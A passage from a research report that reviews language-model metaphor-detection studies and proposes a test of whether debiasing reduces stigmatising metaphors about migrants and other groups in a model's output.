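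Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, argue that evaluators should write down exactly what a disputed concept covers before building anything to measure it. If the definition groups reclaimed slurs with hostile slurs under "profanity", for example, nobody can later use the results to tell them apart. But good definitions are difficult to write. An expert on hateful content gave the lowest possible mark for clarity to all three detailed specifications of hate-based rhetoric they rated, two written by AI and one that the researchers had adapted from published work.

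### Marking metaphors in full texts

Finding metaphors is a separate task from finding stigma. To find metaphors, linguists often compare a word's meaning in context with its more basic meaning, which is usually more concrete or physical. The word counts as a metaphor if the two meanings differ but readers can understand the first by comparing it with the second. For example, "poured" is a metaphor in "migrants poured into the city". Hu and colleagues gave this rule to the model that found metaphors in their training data.

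Fuoli, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Metaphor Identification Using Large Language Models*, asked ten models to mark the metaphorical expressions in 94 full film reviews, where people had already marked 2,599. In an earlier study that they describe, GPT-4 applied the same rule to single sentences and reached an F1 of at most 0.30. Fuoli and colleagues tried three methods. With retrieval, the model could consult the written rules that the human annotators had followed. With prompting, it received instructions, in some versions with four or eight examples. With fine-tuning, it trained on 80 per cent of the reviews and then marked the rest.

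| Method | Best model | Median F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | o3 | 0.74 |
| Prompting, instructions only | o3 | 0.73 |
| Prompting, examples with explanations | o3 | 0.76 |
| Fine-tuning | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.79 |

The choice of model mattered more than the choice of method, since the best results for each method were close together. OpenAI's models scored about 0.20 higher on average than the small open models. The most useful finding for a tester with few labelled texts is probably that o3 reached 0.76 with only a handful of examples. All these models are now old, and newer ones may score higher.

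Fuoli and colleagues also examined the mistakes of the best fine-tuned model. They recorded 189 reasons for missed metaphors, and the most common (59) was that the metaphor was highly conventional, as in "the very near future". "A wave of immigration" may be easy to miss for the same reason. However, conventional metaphors outnumbered creative ones by about nine to one in the reviews, so they would make up most of the misses even if the model found both kinds equally well.

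Other mistakes came from expressions that were true both literally and metaphorically. A reviewer called *Alien* a "dark" film, which could refer to its lighting, its mood or both. Reports on migration have the same problem, because many migrants do cross water. If a newspaper writes that boats arrived in waves, it may be hard to tell whether "waves" refers to the sea or is a metaphor for the people.

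Results from one kind of text may not carry over to another. Leto and colleagues tested how well a small model, Qwen3-8B, could classify verbs as metaphorical or literal. Its F1 was 81.6 out of 100 on a public collection of about 10,000 examples, which may have been in its training data, but 64.2 on 100 examples from tweets about immigration. In the tweets, it was wrong about 16 of the 50 verbs it labelled metaphorical and 22 of the 50 it labelled literal. A single expert judged these examples, so the estimate is rough, but the tweets are more relevant to this report. The choice of model can make a similar difference. In *The Geometry of Metaphor* (2026), the accuracy of open models on one set of nouns ranged from about 65 to 91 per cent.

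These tools detect metaphors but don't classify them as stigmatising or harmless. "A wave of tourists" and "a wave of migrants" contain the same metaphor, and a good detector should mark both. A tester would need a second step to identify what the metaphor describes and judge its effect, and that step would add its own errors. If one program finds 80 per cent of the stigmatising metaphors and another recognises 80 per cent of those as stigmatising, together they detect 64 per cent.

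### A test assembled from these parts

A tester could combine these methods to catch some metaphors that a single method would miss. Researchers have used versions of most of these methods separately, but nobody has tried them all together, so the accuracy of the combination is unknown.

The test would start with two versions of one model, saved just before and just after a single debiasing step. Both would receive the same neutral prompts, which state facts without metaphors the model could repeat. For example, researchers might tell both versions that 4,000 migrants have arrived in a city since March and that 600 need housing, then ask for a news report or a letter to residents. Other prompts would give the same figures for students or tourists. Neutral prompts would miss metaphors that appear only when a user is hostile or a conversation is long. Outsiders couldn't run this comparison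 on most commercial chatbots, because companies seldom release the version from before debiasing.

Testers need many sentences, because stigmatising metaphors may be rare and any reduction in them small. With a perfect detector, a tester would need about 2,300 sentences from each version of a model to have an 80 per cent chance of confirming that the share containing such metaphors had fallen from 2 to 1 per cent. With the detector in the earlier example, false alarms would raise that to about 7,500. Sentences from the same answer tend to resemble one another, so the real number would be higher.

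The tester would then calculate Mendelsohn and Budak's metaphor scores for each target group. If debiasing lowers the water score equally for migrants and tourists, the model may just be writing more plainly. If the score falls more for migrants, that would suggest debiasing had weakened the link between migrants and water.

These scores would miss new metaphors outside the seven source domains. Software that groups metaphors without a preset list, like the program by Leto and colleagues, could find some of them. The scores would also count quotations as the model's own words. If the debiased model added a paragraph criticising politicians who call migration an "invasion", its war score would rise even though its treatment of migrants had arguably improved. Someone would have to separate quoted metaphors from the model's own before comparing the two versions.

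The test also needs an indirect part, because counting metaphors doesn't show whether they affect the model's advice. Both versions would read pairs of briefings that are identical except that one replaces a metaphor with literal wording, then divide a budget between housing, language classes and border checks. The literal wording has to preserve the facts. "Migrants poured into the city" implies large numbers, so the literal version should say that they "arrived in large numbers", not just that they "came". Pairs about tourists would show whether "poured" changes the advice for any crowd or only for migrants. This part would miss metaphors that the tester didn't think to include and those that the model introduces in its own reasoning. Where the reasoning trace is available, the tester could also tag it for stigma.

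Finally, a panel of people from the groups concerned would read a sample of the outputs in context, without knowing which version of the model wrote them. The sample should include sentences that the software didn't flag, because otherwise the panel could correct false alarms but couldn't find metaphors that the software missed. Even then, if 1 in 100 unflagged sentences contained a stigmatising metaphor, a panel that read 300 of them would see only about three.

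The panel would be the best judge of reclaimed words, but its members may disagree about a chatbot's use of them. An autistic person who writes "aspie" is using a word for their own group. A chatbot doesn't belong to the group, so some panel members may accept the word if the user used it first, and others may never accept it. Panel members can also overlook conventional metaphors, as other readers do. One autistic participant in the study by Smith and colleagues saw nothing ableist in a story at first, and came to agree with some of the objections only after reading the notes. The tester should therefore record the panel's judgements both before and after pointing out the metaphors, because panel members would miss some of them on a single reading, and an explanation might persuade them to object to wording that hadn't bothered them.
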